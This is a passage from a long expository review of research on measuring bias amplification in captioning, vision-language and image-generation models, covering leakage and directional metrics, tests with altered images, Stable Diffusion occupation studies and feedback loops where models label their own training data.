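| Without the penalties | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equalizer | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

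The network without the penalties described about a third of the women as men, and the Equalizer reduced this to 13%. On a test set with equal numbers of women and men, the overall error rate fell from 19.3% to 8.1%. The Equalizer achieved this partly by using neutral words more often, but it also described more women correctly.

Burns and colleagues also counted how often gender words occurred with particular objects. Among captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% of those written by humans used a male word, compared with 81% for the network without the penalties and 65% for the Equalizer. For women and umbrellas, the figures were 40%, 64% and 56%. By this count, the Equalizer still amplified both associations, but less than the other network did. Writing "person" more often would by itself produce some of this improvement.

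Hirota and colleagues confirmed that the Equalizer made fewer errors in gender words than the network without the penalties (7.7% compared with 12.9%). But its LIC score for gender was higher, at 11.8 compared with 7.2. Its score for skin tone was not higher.

Both results can hold because the error rate depends only on the gender words, while LIC hides those words and uses the rest of the caption. Wang and Russakovsky give examples of how the rest can get worse. For one image of a woman at a market stall, the ordinary model wrote that a man was selling bananas. The Equalizer correctly wrote "woman", but added a red dress and an umbrella that were not in the image. In other captions it wrongly added a glass of wine and a bikini. These are a few chosen examples, so they do not show how common such errors are.

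Better gender words can even raise leakage without any change in how a model associates words. A captioner like NIC writes one word at a time, and each word influences the next. Suppose a model mentions an umbrella in 60% of captions after writing "woman" and in 20% after writing "man", whatever the image shows. If it gets the gender word right 70% of the time, it mentions umbrellas for

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of the women

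and, by the same calculation, for 32% of the men. If it gets the gender word right 90% of the time, the figures become 56% and 24%. The gap has doubled from 16 to 32 points, so a classifier can guess the person's gender more easily from the umbrella. The less accurate model's mistakes had partly hidden the association, because it described many women with the words it usually used for men.

Nobody has tested how much of the Equalizer's score this accounts for. The training penalties may also have strengthened the association itself by making the model attend more to the person when generating other words.

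### How the second classifier affects the result

Wang and colleagues note that measured leakage is a lower bound, since a better second classifier might find more clues. For labels, varying the size of the classifier and the amount of training data made little difference, and leakage from the COCO model stayed between 68.5% and 71.0%.

Captions are harder to analyse, and the choice of classifier matters more. The classifier needs an encoder, a network that turns the sentence into numbers. NIC's score of 3.7 came from an LSTM encoder, which reads one word at a time. With a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, the score was −0.8, which would count as dampening. However, Hirota and colleagues found that NIC had the lowest score and the Equalizer the highest with each of their three encoders.

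Nair and colleagues' tests cast doubt on that ranking. With an LSTM encoder, they obtained LIC scores of 4.1 for the Equalizer and 1.1 for NIC, in the same order as before. With an RNN, a simpler encoder, the scores were −4.6 and 3.4, reversing the order. Whether the Equalizer appears to amplify gender bias more than NIC therefore depends on the encoder, at least in their version of the test.

The difference in vocabulary causes another problem, because replacing all the rarer words in human captions with one marker can erase clues about gender. If a model never uses "tire" or "diaper", "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" become identical. The human captions then seem less biased than they are, which exaggerates the model's amplification. Nair and colleagues instead replaced each missing word with the closest word in the model's vocabulary, such as "wheel" for "tire". On average, this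 raised the leakage score of the human captions by 4% to 6%, depending on how they measured closeness.

LIC also ignores the image. In *ImageCaptioner2*, Abdelrahman, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that takes the image into account by using a captioning model in place of the text classifier. They report a correlation of 80% with human judgements of bias, compared with 54% for LIC. Nair and colleagues object that the new measure mixes bias in the images with bias in the captions, because it assumes that an image with the person hidden contains no clues about gender.

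LIC, like the co-occurrence score, does not show the direction of influence. Wang and Russakovsky's directional score shows it for labels, but fails on balanced data. When an object appears equally often with women and men, any rise in women's share of the gender predictions means an equal fall in men's. The formula applies the same sign to both changes, so they cancel and the T→A score is zero whatever the model predicts.

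### Direction on balanced data

The DPA measure (directional predictability amplification) of Tokas and colleagues combines leakage with direction. For the influence of gender on the task prediction (A→T), one classifier guesses the true task labels from a person's true gender, and another guesses the model's task predictions from the same information. If *D* is the first classifier's performance and *M* the second's, then

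DPA = (*M* − *D*)/(*M* + *D*).

In the opposite direction (T→A), the classifiers use the true task labels to guess the true gender and the model's gender predictions. As in the 2018 method, random flips first make the true labels as inaccurate as the predictions.

The score measures relative change and lies between −1 and 1. A rise in performance from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a score of 0.03, while a rise from 0 to 0.05 gives 1. Tokas and colleagues consider this an advantage, since introducing a bias into unbiased data seems worse than adding slightly to an existing one. But a very small absolute change can therefore produce a high score.

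They repeated their masking test on 6,156 COCO images in which 12 kinds of object appeared equally often with women and men. As they hid more of each person, the vision transformer's T→A score rose from 0.023 to 0.028, then 0.038, then 0.104. Wang and Russakovsky's score and the 2017 co-occurrence score stayed at zero, and the 2018 leakage measure showed no steady trend. In one example, the network relied on skis and ski poles, which were not among the 12 labelled objects. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation of how amplification can arise from balanced data.

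On balanced imSitu data, Tokas and colleagues ranked nine networks by how strongly the concept of gender influenced their activity predictions. Ranking the networks by DPA gave the same order, but the highest DPA score was only 0.0034, so the differences were between networks that hardly amplified the bias. The 2018 leakage measure also gave values close to zero, although Wang and colleagues had found 21.6 points on similar data. The two papers used different networks and may have scored the second classifier differently, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

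DPA gives one total for each direction, so amplification for cooking can cancel dampening for gardening. It also treats data as unbiased only if every combination of group and label is equally common. If a company hires 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants, the hiring rate is 25% for both, but DPA counts the data as biased because the combinations aren't equally common. Tokas and colleagues recommend Wang and Russakovsky's score for such cases.

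DPA needs labels, so Nair and colleagues developed DBAC, a version for captions. They tested it by hiding people in the images given to BLIP, a captioning model. As they hid more of each person, its T→A score (multiplied by 100) rose from 10 to 33, while LIC fell from 11 to almost zero, but not steadily.

DBAC also scores the Equalizer separately in each direction. Its T→A score was slightly lower than NIC's (25.5 against 27.4), and its A→T score was much higher (−8.9 against −43.7). Nair and colleagues conclude that the Equalizer reduced T→A bias but worsened A→T bias, which fits the captions that Wang and Russakovsky showed. The T→A reduction is uncertain, because the Equalizer scored higher than NIC in that direction with three of the six encoders that Nair and colleagues trained on COCO.

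The A→T scores are also hard to interpret. They were negative for all 13 models tested, so the Equalizer dampened the bias, though less than NIC did. LIC, by contrast, had shown amplification for every model in the 2022 study. One possible reason is that DBAC multiplies the classifier's performance by how often the captions mention the objects. If a model's captions mention objects half as often as human captions do and are equally revealing about gender, the formula gives (0.5 − 1)/(0.5 + 1), or −33 after multiplying by 100, so a model can seem to dampen bias simply because its captions leave objects out.

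## Pretrained models, from LXMERT to current systems

Most of the models described so far learned one task from one labelled dataset, so researchers could compare their predictions with that dataset. Newer models usually learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns how images and text go together from a very large collection of captioned images. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as VQA. A skew in its answers could come from either stage.

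### LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP after each stage

In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) examined whether models that amplify gender bias after pretraining also do so after fine-tuning. They studied three model families, LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP. For a controlled comparison, they used two versions of LXMERT that had the same design and settings but were trained on different images, about 180,000 for one and 3 million for the other.

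To test pretrained models, the researchers hid the words in a caption that reveal gender, so that "A woman walking her dog" became "A ___ walking ___ dog". The model filled the gaps using the image and the rest of the caption. Each image was labelled male, female or neutral, based on the wording of its captions. The researchers then calculated the T→A score, which here measures the influence of 100 common nouns, such as "tennis" and "umbrella", on the gender of the predicted word.

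The study counted only the most probable word for each gap. It also tried adding up the probabilities of all the male, female and neutral words, but the three totals were nearly equal and the results were inconclusive. It therefore can't show how much of a skew comes from having to choose a single word, which Jia and colleagues could show for role labelling.

For the fine-tuned models, Cabello and colleagues used questions about people from VQA v2 and GQA. They took the gender from the question and measured its influence on the answer (A→T). They left out yes/no and numerical answers, so the results do not cover counting questions. They tested BLIP at this stage only.

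They also tried to reduce the bias with one extra epoch of pretraining (one more pass through the data) on captions without gendered words. For example, "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog". The share of neutral captions rose steadily from 15% to 100%, because the researchers expected a sudden switch to make the model lose much of what it had already learned.

The table gives the scores for LXMERT in percentage points. Negative scores mean dampening. The VQA figures are averages of six fine-tuning runs.

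| Model | Pretrained, COCO captions (T→A) | Fine-tuned, VQA v2, male (A→T) | Fine-tuned, VQA v2, female (A→T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, 180,000 images | −3.6 | −3.1 | −5.0 |
| Same, with neutral epoch | −0.1 | −3.0 | −5.4 |
| LXMERT, 3 million images | −6.2 | −1.7 | −6.7 |
| Same, with neutral epoch | −0.1 | −1.6 | −6.3 |

None of these scores shows amplification. The larger version of ALBEF also dampened the associations in COCO by 7.4 points after pretraining, and every model dampened gender bias on the question-answering tasks. Mistakes unrelated to gender may account for some of this dampening, as in the experiments with inverted colours. The averages could also hide amplification for particular words.

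The neutral epoch changed LXMERT's pretraining scores by 3.5 and 6.0 points, but changed its VQA scores by less than half a point. In the other models, the effect on the answers varied with the model and the task. Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias amplification after pretraining is independent of bias amplification after fine-tuning.

The LXMERT results support this, but they come from comparing a T→A score with an A→T score, which Wang and Russakovsky warn against. The conclusion is also based on a handful of models, most of which the researchers fine-tuned only once.

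The scores near zero after the neutral epoch may also partly reflect LXMERT's greater use of neutral words, which filled the gaps about 37% of the time, up from 20%. The accuracy calculation counted a neutral word as correct whatever the person's gender. If the amplification score used the same rule, a model that always wrote "person" would score exactly zero. The effect was less consistent in ALBEF, whose score on COCO went from −7.4 to −5.2 with neutral captions from COCO and to −7.9 with neutral captions from the web.

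### Accuracy gaps and image searches

The neutral epoch had a clearer effect on differences in accuracy between groups. On VQA v2, the gap between the best and worst of the three groups fell from 4.8 to 1.5 points in one version of LXMERT and from 6.0 to 2.4 in the other. In ALBEF and BLIP the gap was already 1.4 points or less, and it changed by at most 0.2. On GQA the gap widened slightly in both versions of LXMERT and in BLIP.

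LXMERT was least accurate on questions with neutral words such as "person", rather than on questions about women. After extra training with neutral captions, the version pretrained on 180,000 images improved on these questions from 72.7% to 79.3%, as would be expected. Overall accuracy on VQA v2 also rose, from 70.3% to 71.6%, but Cabello and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra training itself, because an additional epoch with the original captions had a similar effect.

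They also used captions that did not mention gender as queries to search a collection of photographs. All the models returned mostly images from the neutral group, and about twice as many images of men as of women. The collection contained 345 images labelled male and 207 labelled female, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, so most of the imbalance in the search results could come from the collection itself.

### Bias transfer in CLIP

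In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested the link between the two stages with more models. They used CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and often supplies the visual part of larger systems. They chose ten of 29 CLIP versions, all with similar general accuracy but with different levels of bias. They joined each to the same language model, Phi-3, by training a small connecting network while leaving CLIP and Phi-3 unchanged. The training data and settings were the same for all ten, so differences in the results should come mainly from the CLIP versions.

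The researchers measured bias in CLIP itself by how accurately it matched images with captions for different groups, and by which faces it retrieved for neutral descriptions. After the second stage, they measured accuracy gaps, leakage from captions and, for VQA v2, the A→T score for the 50 most common answers. They then checked whether the models that were most biased before the second stage were also the most biased after it.

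They made 28 such comparisons, covering gender, skin tone and other attributes. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). Chance alone should produce one or two significant results in 28 comparisons. But a rank correlation among ten models must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the connecting network removes most of the differences between the CLIP models because it has to convert their outputs into a form that the same language model can use. The average similarity between the ten models' representations of images rose from 0.940 to 0.994 during the second stage, which supports this explanation. Pretraining could still matter, because the correlations would not reveal a bias that all ten versions of CLIP had acquired and kept. The correlations also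 do not show whether the models amplified the skew in VQA v2, since models that all dampen a bias can still differ in how much they dampen it.

Measured bias also depended on the kind of picture. The researchers divided a photo collection into groups of similar images, such as sports scenes and people with guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on the guitar pictures. The mix of scenes in a benchmark can therefore change which model appears most biased.

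### Measuring without the training data

All these comparisons rely on datasets that researchers can inspect, but the developers of most current systems do not disclose their training data. Even the original CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs that Sarridis and colleagues describe as proprietary. Current systems also learn from enormous amounts of text without images, so a full count of how often chickens have two legs in the training data would have to include sentences as well as pictures.

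Without the training frequencies, nobody can calculate whether a model gives an answer more often than it appeared in training. Researchers can still compare the model's outputs with the true labels of a test set, as Hall and colleagues did. A surplus of one answer shows that the model gives it too often, but not that the answer was common in training. For the few models with public training data, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, researchers can compare the outputs with that data directly.

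Many researchers instead show a model an image that contradicts a familiar answer and count how often the model gives that answer anyway. This measures reliance on a prior, which is not the same as amplification. Suppose 99.9% of the chickens in a model's training data have two legs. A model that ignores the image and answers "2" for every chicken gives that answer only 0.1 percentage points more often than it is true in the training data.

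### Counting stripes and legs in altered images

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind, built from familiar things with one detail changed. These include an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three, national flags with a star added or removed, chessboards with a missing piece, and 91 animals with an extra leg. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Many earlier tests had put the misleading answer in the question, so it was hard to tell whether the model's answer came from the prior or the wording.

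Five leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of all their answers were the familiar ones.

| Task | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2.1% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% |
| Stripes, circles and other parts of logos | 6.1% |
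| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% |
| Marks in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% |
| Pieces on a chessboard | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions (yes/no questions) | 50.9% |

When the models miscounted an animal's legs, they gave the usual number for that animal 94% of the time. On the optical illusions, where random guessing would be right half the time, the models answered correctly for about 78% of the originals but only 24% of the versions altered to reverse the correct answer.

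The grids instead test reliance on context within the image. The researchers invented the patterns, so the misleading answer came from the neighbouring cells and not from anything common in training. When the models miscounted the marks in the odd cell, 56% of their answers matched the surrounding pattern.

Vo and colleagues also asked two of the models each question five times, and the most frequent answer made up 93% of the replies on average. Such systems usually choose their words partly at random, so the replies would have varied more if the familiar answer had been only slightly more probable than the others. Choosing a single answer therefore probably explains less here than in the example of people in heavy coats, where the most probable answer had a probability of only 66%.

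### Prior knowledge and difficulty in counting

A model may give a wrong but familiar answer because its prior overrode clear visual evidence, or because it could not count the parts and fell back on its prior. Vo and colleagues' experiments suggest that both happened.

Removing the background or redrawing the image to look less familiar raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and reduced the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. Correct answers replaced roughly half of the lost familiar answers, and other mistakes replaced the rest. These changes may also have made the details easier to pick out. A cleaner experiment kept the image unchanged and printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above it, which lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

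Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised accuracy by just 1.9 points. Stronger hints affected two models differently on the animal pictures. The researchers showed each model examples of animals with normal and abnormal numbers of legs, and told it that the next animal was unusual.

| Model | Familiar answers, without and with the hints | Accuracy, without and with the hints |
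|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% → 30% | 10% → 61% |
| o4-mini | 97% → 13% | 0.2% → 8% |

Weakening the prior was enough for GPT-4.1 to give many correct answers. o4-mini almost stopped giving the familiar answer but still rarely counted correctly.

Vo and colleagues also examined the internals of a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. Like most such systems, it has a vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, and a language model, which produces the answer. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was right 95% of the time, while the complete model was right only 50% of the time and answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The encoder's output therefore contained the information about the extra leg, but the model did not use it.

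They conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but the same model was right only 66% of the time when it had to distinguish four plain rectangles from five, where no familiar answer competes with the image. The simple classifier also had an advantage over a general model because it had trained on thousands of examples of exactly this distinction.

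### Longer reasoning and newer models

Some models reason at length before they answer. Vo and colleagues compared questions on which Grok-4, o3 and o4-mini had reasoned for different lengths. Accuracy rose with length to a peak of about 40% and then declined. Familiar answers became steadily less common as reasoning grew longer, so very long reasoning tended to end in some other wrong number. The model o3 did no recorded reasoning on 36% of the questions.

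These figures do not show that longer reasoning first helps and then harms, because the study did not vary how long a model reasoned about the same picture. Harder pictures may lead to longer reasoning. When o4-mini could also write code to crop and enlarge the image, its accuracy kept rising with the time it spent. But it used these tools on only 30% of the questions, and its overall accuracy rose only from 23% to 25%.

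The most recent general-purpose models in the study were GPT-5, which scored 31%, and Grok-4, which scored 18%. GPT-5 counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but animal legs only 5%. Grok-4 gave the familiar answer much less often than the first five models (54% of the time, compared with 76%) but was hardly more accurate. Small models trained specifically to count did better than most. Moondream-2B, with about two billion parameters, answered correctly for 74% of the altered animals.

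All these results date from 2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so the scores do not show how the best current systems perform. Familiar answers were less common, at 39%, in the 2026 *CounterCount* test mentioned at the beginning, but that test used different pictures, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

### When the sentence suggests the wrong word

A prior can also come from the text that accompanies an image. In one example from *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model has to complete the sentence "Some women are playing ___ on the beach." The text alone suggests volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball.

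Fang and colleagues tested five open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 families. They asked each model to complete the sentence without the image, then focused on cases where this answer was wrong. They called a case biased if the model repeated the wrong word after receiving the image, and unbiased if it changed to a correct word.

They asked further questions about each image to find where the process failed. In the example, they asked whether anyone was playing soccer, whether the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball, and whether the women were playing volleyball or the men soccer. The table shows how often the smallest Gemma model answered correctly.

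| Question | Biased cases | Unbiased cases |
|---|---|---|
| Is the right thing in the image? | 93% | 99% |
| Who is doing what? | 88% | 94% |
| Is the misleading description false? | 16% | 60% |

Even in the biased cases, the model usually recognised the soccer game and connected it with the women, but it mostly failed to reject the false description. The other models showed the same pattern, with an average difference between biased and unbiased cases of 34 points on the last question and about 10 on the others. The 34-point difference is partly expected, because the last question, whether the women are playing volleyball, nearly repeats the original mistake.

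To measure the strength of the prior, Fang and colleagues used the probabilities that a model assigned without the image:

prior score = P(text-only answer) / [P(text-only answer) + P(correct answer)].

If the model gives "volleyball" 60% and "soccer" 15%, the score is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. In all five models, answers given with the image were less accurate when the score was higher. The formula may explain part of this relation. When the text-only answer is already correct, the two probabilities are the same and the score is 0.5, so the sentences with low scores can include the easiest ones.

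A stricter comparison used only cases in which a model had answered all the further questions correctly. The models' final answers were still less accurate when the prior score was 0.99 or higher, by 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points depending on the model. The largest difference comes from small groups, with ten mistakes in 99 cases at those high scores compared with one in 43.

Fang and colleagues also rewrote sentences to weaken the prior without changing the facts. For example, they replaced "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her" in a sentence about a girl smelling a mushroom. Such changes could alter the model's final answer even when its answers to the further questions stayed the same. The researchers selected these examples to show that this can happen, so the examples are not evidence of how often it does.

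This study is good evidence that the models rely on a prior, but it does not measure amplification. The researchers took the prior from each model's answers without the image and did not compare it with how often women play volleyball in the training data.

### Why ambiguous workers become men

In the earlier example from Marin-Llobet and colleagues, four models had to guess the gender of faceless workers and answered "male" for most of the hairdressers. The tendency depended heavily on the question. When asked only what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and described 80% of the delivery drivers as men.

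All four models identified most of the make-up artists as women, and three identified most of the nurses as women. Only 7% of pilots in the United States are women, but the models answered "female" for between 12% and 42% of the pilots. Compared with labour statistics, the same models therefore exaggerated the gender imbalance in one occupation, reversed it in another and understated it among pilots.

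The researchers compared the models' internal representation of each part of an image with those of words such as "father" and "girl" at successive layers of the network. For florists and hairdressers, the representations were closer to female words in the middle layers, but this association weakened sharply towards the output. Associations with men generally remained strong throughout. A version of Qwen2-VL that had not yet been trained to follow instructions showed a milder form of the same pattern.

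Clothing also affected internal gender associations. Giving a construction worker a pink hat roughly halved the association with men, and dressing a nurse in pink scrubs instead of blue more than doubled the association with women. These results depend on a particular method of translating image representations into words, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues have not fully tested how much another method would change them.

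Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that the higher overall frequency of men in the training images is enough to explain the "male" answers, and they leave the cause open. A model that relied only on this frequency would answer "male" whenever gender was unclear, as in the heavy-coats example. But an accurate model would also use the occupation, which these models do encode in their middle layers.

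The experiment shows a male default when the models have to guess. Without the training frequencies, it cannot show whether this is bias amplification.

### Does a larger model rely less on priors?

The evidence on model size is mixed. Fang and colleagues observed that larger models more often used the image to correct a misleading sentence, and they expect future tests will need harder cases to reveal the problem. In Vo and colleagues' test, by contrast, the larger model in both pairs of related models gave the familiar answer more often. The rate rose from 53% to 68% between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 59% to 72% between the smaller and larger Pixtral models. These are only two pairs, but a larger model may have learned the familiar facts more thoroughly without improving as much at counting.

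Sarridis and colleagues' comparison of 194 models suggests that size helps mainly when the visual cues fit the correct answer. In the UrbanCars test, the background and a nearby object can either fit the type of car or suggest the wrong one. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues fitted the car, but only 0.16 when both were misleading. Accuracy's correlation with the amount of training data was about the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

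Larger models may therefore use context better, which helps only when the context points to the right answer. General accuracy was also a poor predictor of accuracy when cues were misleading. Among models within about two points of each other on ImageNet, a standard recognition test, accuracy on the worst UrbanCars subgroup ranged from 31% to 86%.

The result for model size depended somewhat on the wording of the descriptions the models had to match. With a larger set of descriptions, the correlation between model size and accuracy on the worst UrbanCars subgroup rose from 0.05 to 0.19, still well below the correlation on ImageNet. The study measures reliance on misleading cues, not whether the models exaggerate the associations in their training data or merely reproduce them.

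## Image generators, and models trained on model outputs

Labelling systems usually output the most probable answer, which can exaggerate patterns in the training data. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and can produce a different picture each time, so it could show female engineers as often as its training data does. Stable Diffusion's training images are public, so Seshadri and colleagues could check whether it does.

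### Occupations in Stable Diffusion

The researchers chose 62 occupations and wrote four prompts for each, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They generated 500 images per prompt and compared them with 500 random training images whose captions named the occupation. A classifier labelled the person's gender in both sets. They kept only images that had a single face and whose gender the classifier predicted with at least 90% probability.

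For each occupation, the amplification is

|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|,

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images. For the engineers described earlier, it is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 points. The formula ignores direction, so an occupation that went from 40% women to 60% would score zero. The researchers left out occupations whose majority changed in this way.

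Measured amplification averaged 12.57 points over all occupations and prompts, but this may partly reflect a difference between the prompts and the training captions. The prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. Captions also mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. For mechanics, the caption stated the gender in 68% of training images showing women and 30% of those showing men.

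Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 training images of mechanics show women. At the rates above, about 14 of the women and 24 of the men have captions that state their gender. The other 6 women and 56 men are captioned only "mechanic", so women make up about 10% of this group. A generator that shows a woman 10% of the time when prompted with only "mechanic" therefore matches the training images with that caption. But it seems to amplify the bias by 10 points when compared with all 100 images.

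Captions and prompts differed in other ways too. Training captions with the word "president" often referred to the heads of companies or sports organisations, but the generated presidents looked like national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also used a language model to find the 500 captions for each occupation that were most similar to the prompt. The table shows the amplification in percentage points, on average and for two of the four prompts.

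| Training captions used for comparison | All four prompts | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Without gender words | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

Matching the captions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The rest was statistically distinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts. It could be real amplification or come from differences the matching missed. Small changes in wording had large effects. For example, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

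To remove the mismatch completely, the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts and generated ten images from each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This average is low partly because many captions state the gender, and the generated images matched it 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures were significantly above zero, so the model did amplify the bias, but far less than the first comparison suggested.

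People who type short prompts still get the more skewed images, but the matched comparison changes the likely explanation. If the skew comes mainly from how captions mention gender, developers could reduce it by rewriting the training captions to resemble real prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

### Guidance and other settings

Some of the remaining amplification may come from guidance, a technique that makes generated images fit the prompt more closely. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, it calculates one direction of change for the prompt and another for no prompt at all. Guidance exaggerates the difference:

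guided direction = *s*(prompt) + *w* × [*s*(prompt) − *s*(no prompt)].

Here *s* is the calculated direction and *w* is the strength of the guidance, which is off when *w* is zero.

A simplified calculation shows how this can affect gender. Suppose that, without guidance, women make up 70% of the nurses a model generates and 50% of the people it generates when given no prompt. The word "nurse" then raises the odds of a woman from 1:1 to about 2.3:1. Setting *w* to 1 roughly applies that increase a second time, giving odds of 5.4:1, or 84% women. But if women made up 80% of the people generated without a prompt, "nurse" would lower the odds. Guidance would lower them further, reducing women's share of the nurses from 70% to about 58%, even though most of the nurses generated without guidance were women.

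*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) reports both effects in a test with coloured digits. Without guidance, the proportion of red digits was within about two percentage points of the training data, and the gap widened as guidance increased. The generator amplified the colour bias in opposite directions when guided separately by two classifiers with opposite biases.

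Generators without prompts or guidance also stay fairly close to their data. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such models on celebrity portraits and on pictures of clothes. For clear-cut attributes, the frequency in generated images differed from that in real images by an average of 0.71 points for the portraits and 0.98 for the clothes. For attributes that vary by degree, the average differences were 3.25 and 4.73 points. These are absolute differences, so they count both rises and falls in frequency.

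The larger differences may reflect the measurement more than the generator. A classifier has to set a threshold for deciding whether an image has an attribute. If many images fall close to that threshold, a slight change in appearance moves many of them across it.

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept the trained models fixed and changed only how they generated images. On digits with coloured backgrounds, the same model reduced the bias when guidance was weak and amplified it when guidance was strong. Using more generation steps also increased the bias. In Stable Diffusion's portraits of a lawyer, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% with more steps, and kept rising after image quality had levelled off.

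Roos and colleagues did not compare the lawyers with the training data, so this result shows only that the skew depends on the settings. An amplification figure for a generator is therefore specific to the settings used as well as to the model. The researchers suggest that a very large number of steps comes closest to what the model has learned.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison with training data in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used automatic classifiers to label the gender of nearly 200 million people in a public dataset of captioned images. For each of more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared women's share of the training images with their share of the images Stable Diffusion generated. The two shares were strongly correlated (0.80), and a straight line accounted for about 64% of the variation between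 words.

This shows that the training data strongly influences the output, but it does not measure amplification. A generator that doubled every imbalance, producing 40% women where the data had 45% and 30% where it had 40%, would still give a perfect straight-line fit. The versions of Stable Diffusion in the study were also trained on a larger, related dataset, which Girrbach and colleagues expected to be similar.

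*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares images from four recent models with US labour statistics instead of the models' training data. Women are 48% of scientists in the statistics but 1% to 18% in the images, depending on the model. The paper calls this gap bias amplification, but it could also reflect a skew already in the training images.

### When a model labels its own training data

Generated pictures and automatic labels end up on the internet, where developers collect data for new models. Taori and Hashimoto studied what happens to a bias when this process repeats. Their loop has four steps:

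1. People label a set of images, and developers train a model on it.
2. New images arrive. People label some of them, and the current model labels the rest.
3. Developers add all the new images and labels to the training set.
4. They train a new model from scratch on the larger set and go back to step 2.

The photographs are real throughout, and only some of the labels come from a model.

The researchers ran this loop on imSitu, the role-labelling dataset. They started with 20,000 images and added 5,000 in each round, with the model labelling either 80% or 50% of the additions. In a group of activities that mostly involved women, women made up 70% of the people in the data but 90% in the first model's predictions.

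The first round shows how the bias gets into the data. Suppose these percentages applied to all the images. At the 80% setting, the enlarged training set would contain 21,000 images with human labels, 70% of them "woman", and 4,000 with model labels, 90% of them "woman". Overall, 73.2% of the images would be labelled "woman", so the second model would learn from more skewed data than the first.

After 16 rounds, women made up 97% of the predictions when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and 95% when it labelled half. In activities where women made up 20% to 40% of the labelled people, their share of the predictions fell below 10%. Predictions for activities with stronger skews also moved further towards the majority gender. A general preference for one gender, like the excess of men in the COCO predictions, could not produce changes in both directions.

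Most of the amplification occurred before the loop began. The first model added 20 points, and the next 16 rounds added seven points at one setting and five at the other. The loop could not have added much more, though, because the share was already close to 100%.

### A limit on the growth of bias

Taori and Hashimoto proved that the bias stays within a limit if each model's outputs are about as skewed as its own training data. They call this property consistent calibration. It must hold for any labels the loop produces, as well as the original ones.

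The limit follows from a short calculation. Let *δ* be the number of points by which each model exceeds the skew of its training set. Each round adds *m* images with human labels and *k* with model labels. Suppose the training set eventually settles at *b* points above the original skew. The model's outputs are then *b* + *δ* points above it. The human labels add no excess, so

*b* = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (*b* + *δ*),

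which gives *b* = (*k*/*m*) × *δ*. The excess in the outputs is therefore

*b* + *δ* = (*m* + *k*)/*m* × *δ*.

Their theorem shows that this is an upper limit for every round, provided *δ* does not grow with the dataset. If the model labels half of the new data, the final excess is at most twice *δ*. If it labels 80%, the limit is five times *δ*, and without any new human labels there is no limit.

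For imSitu, *δ* was about 20 points, so the limits were 40 and 100 points above the original 70% women. Both exceed 100%, so the theorem gives no useful protection there. The theorem was more informative in a test with small pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 points with 80% model labels and 0.3 points with 50%. Accuracy improved as the dataset grew, so developers who checked only accuracy would have missed the small increase in bias.

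### Drawing answers at random or choosing the likeliest

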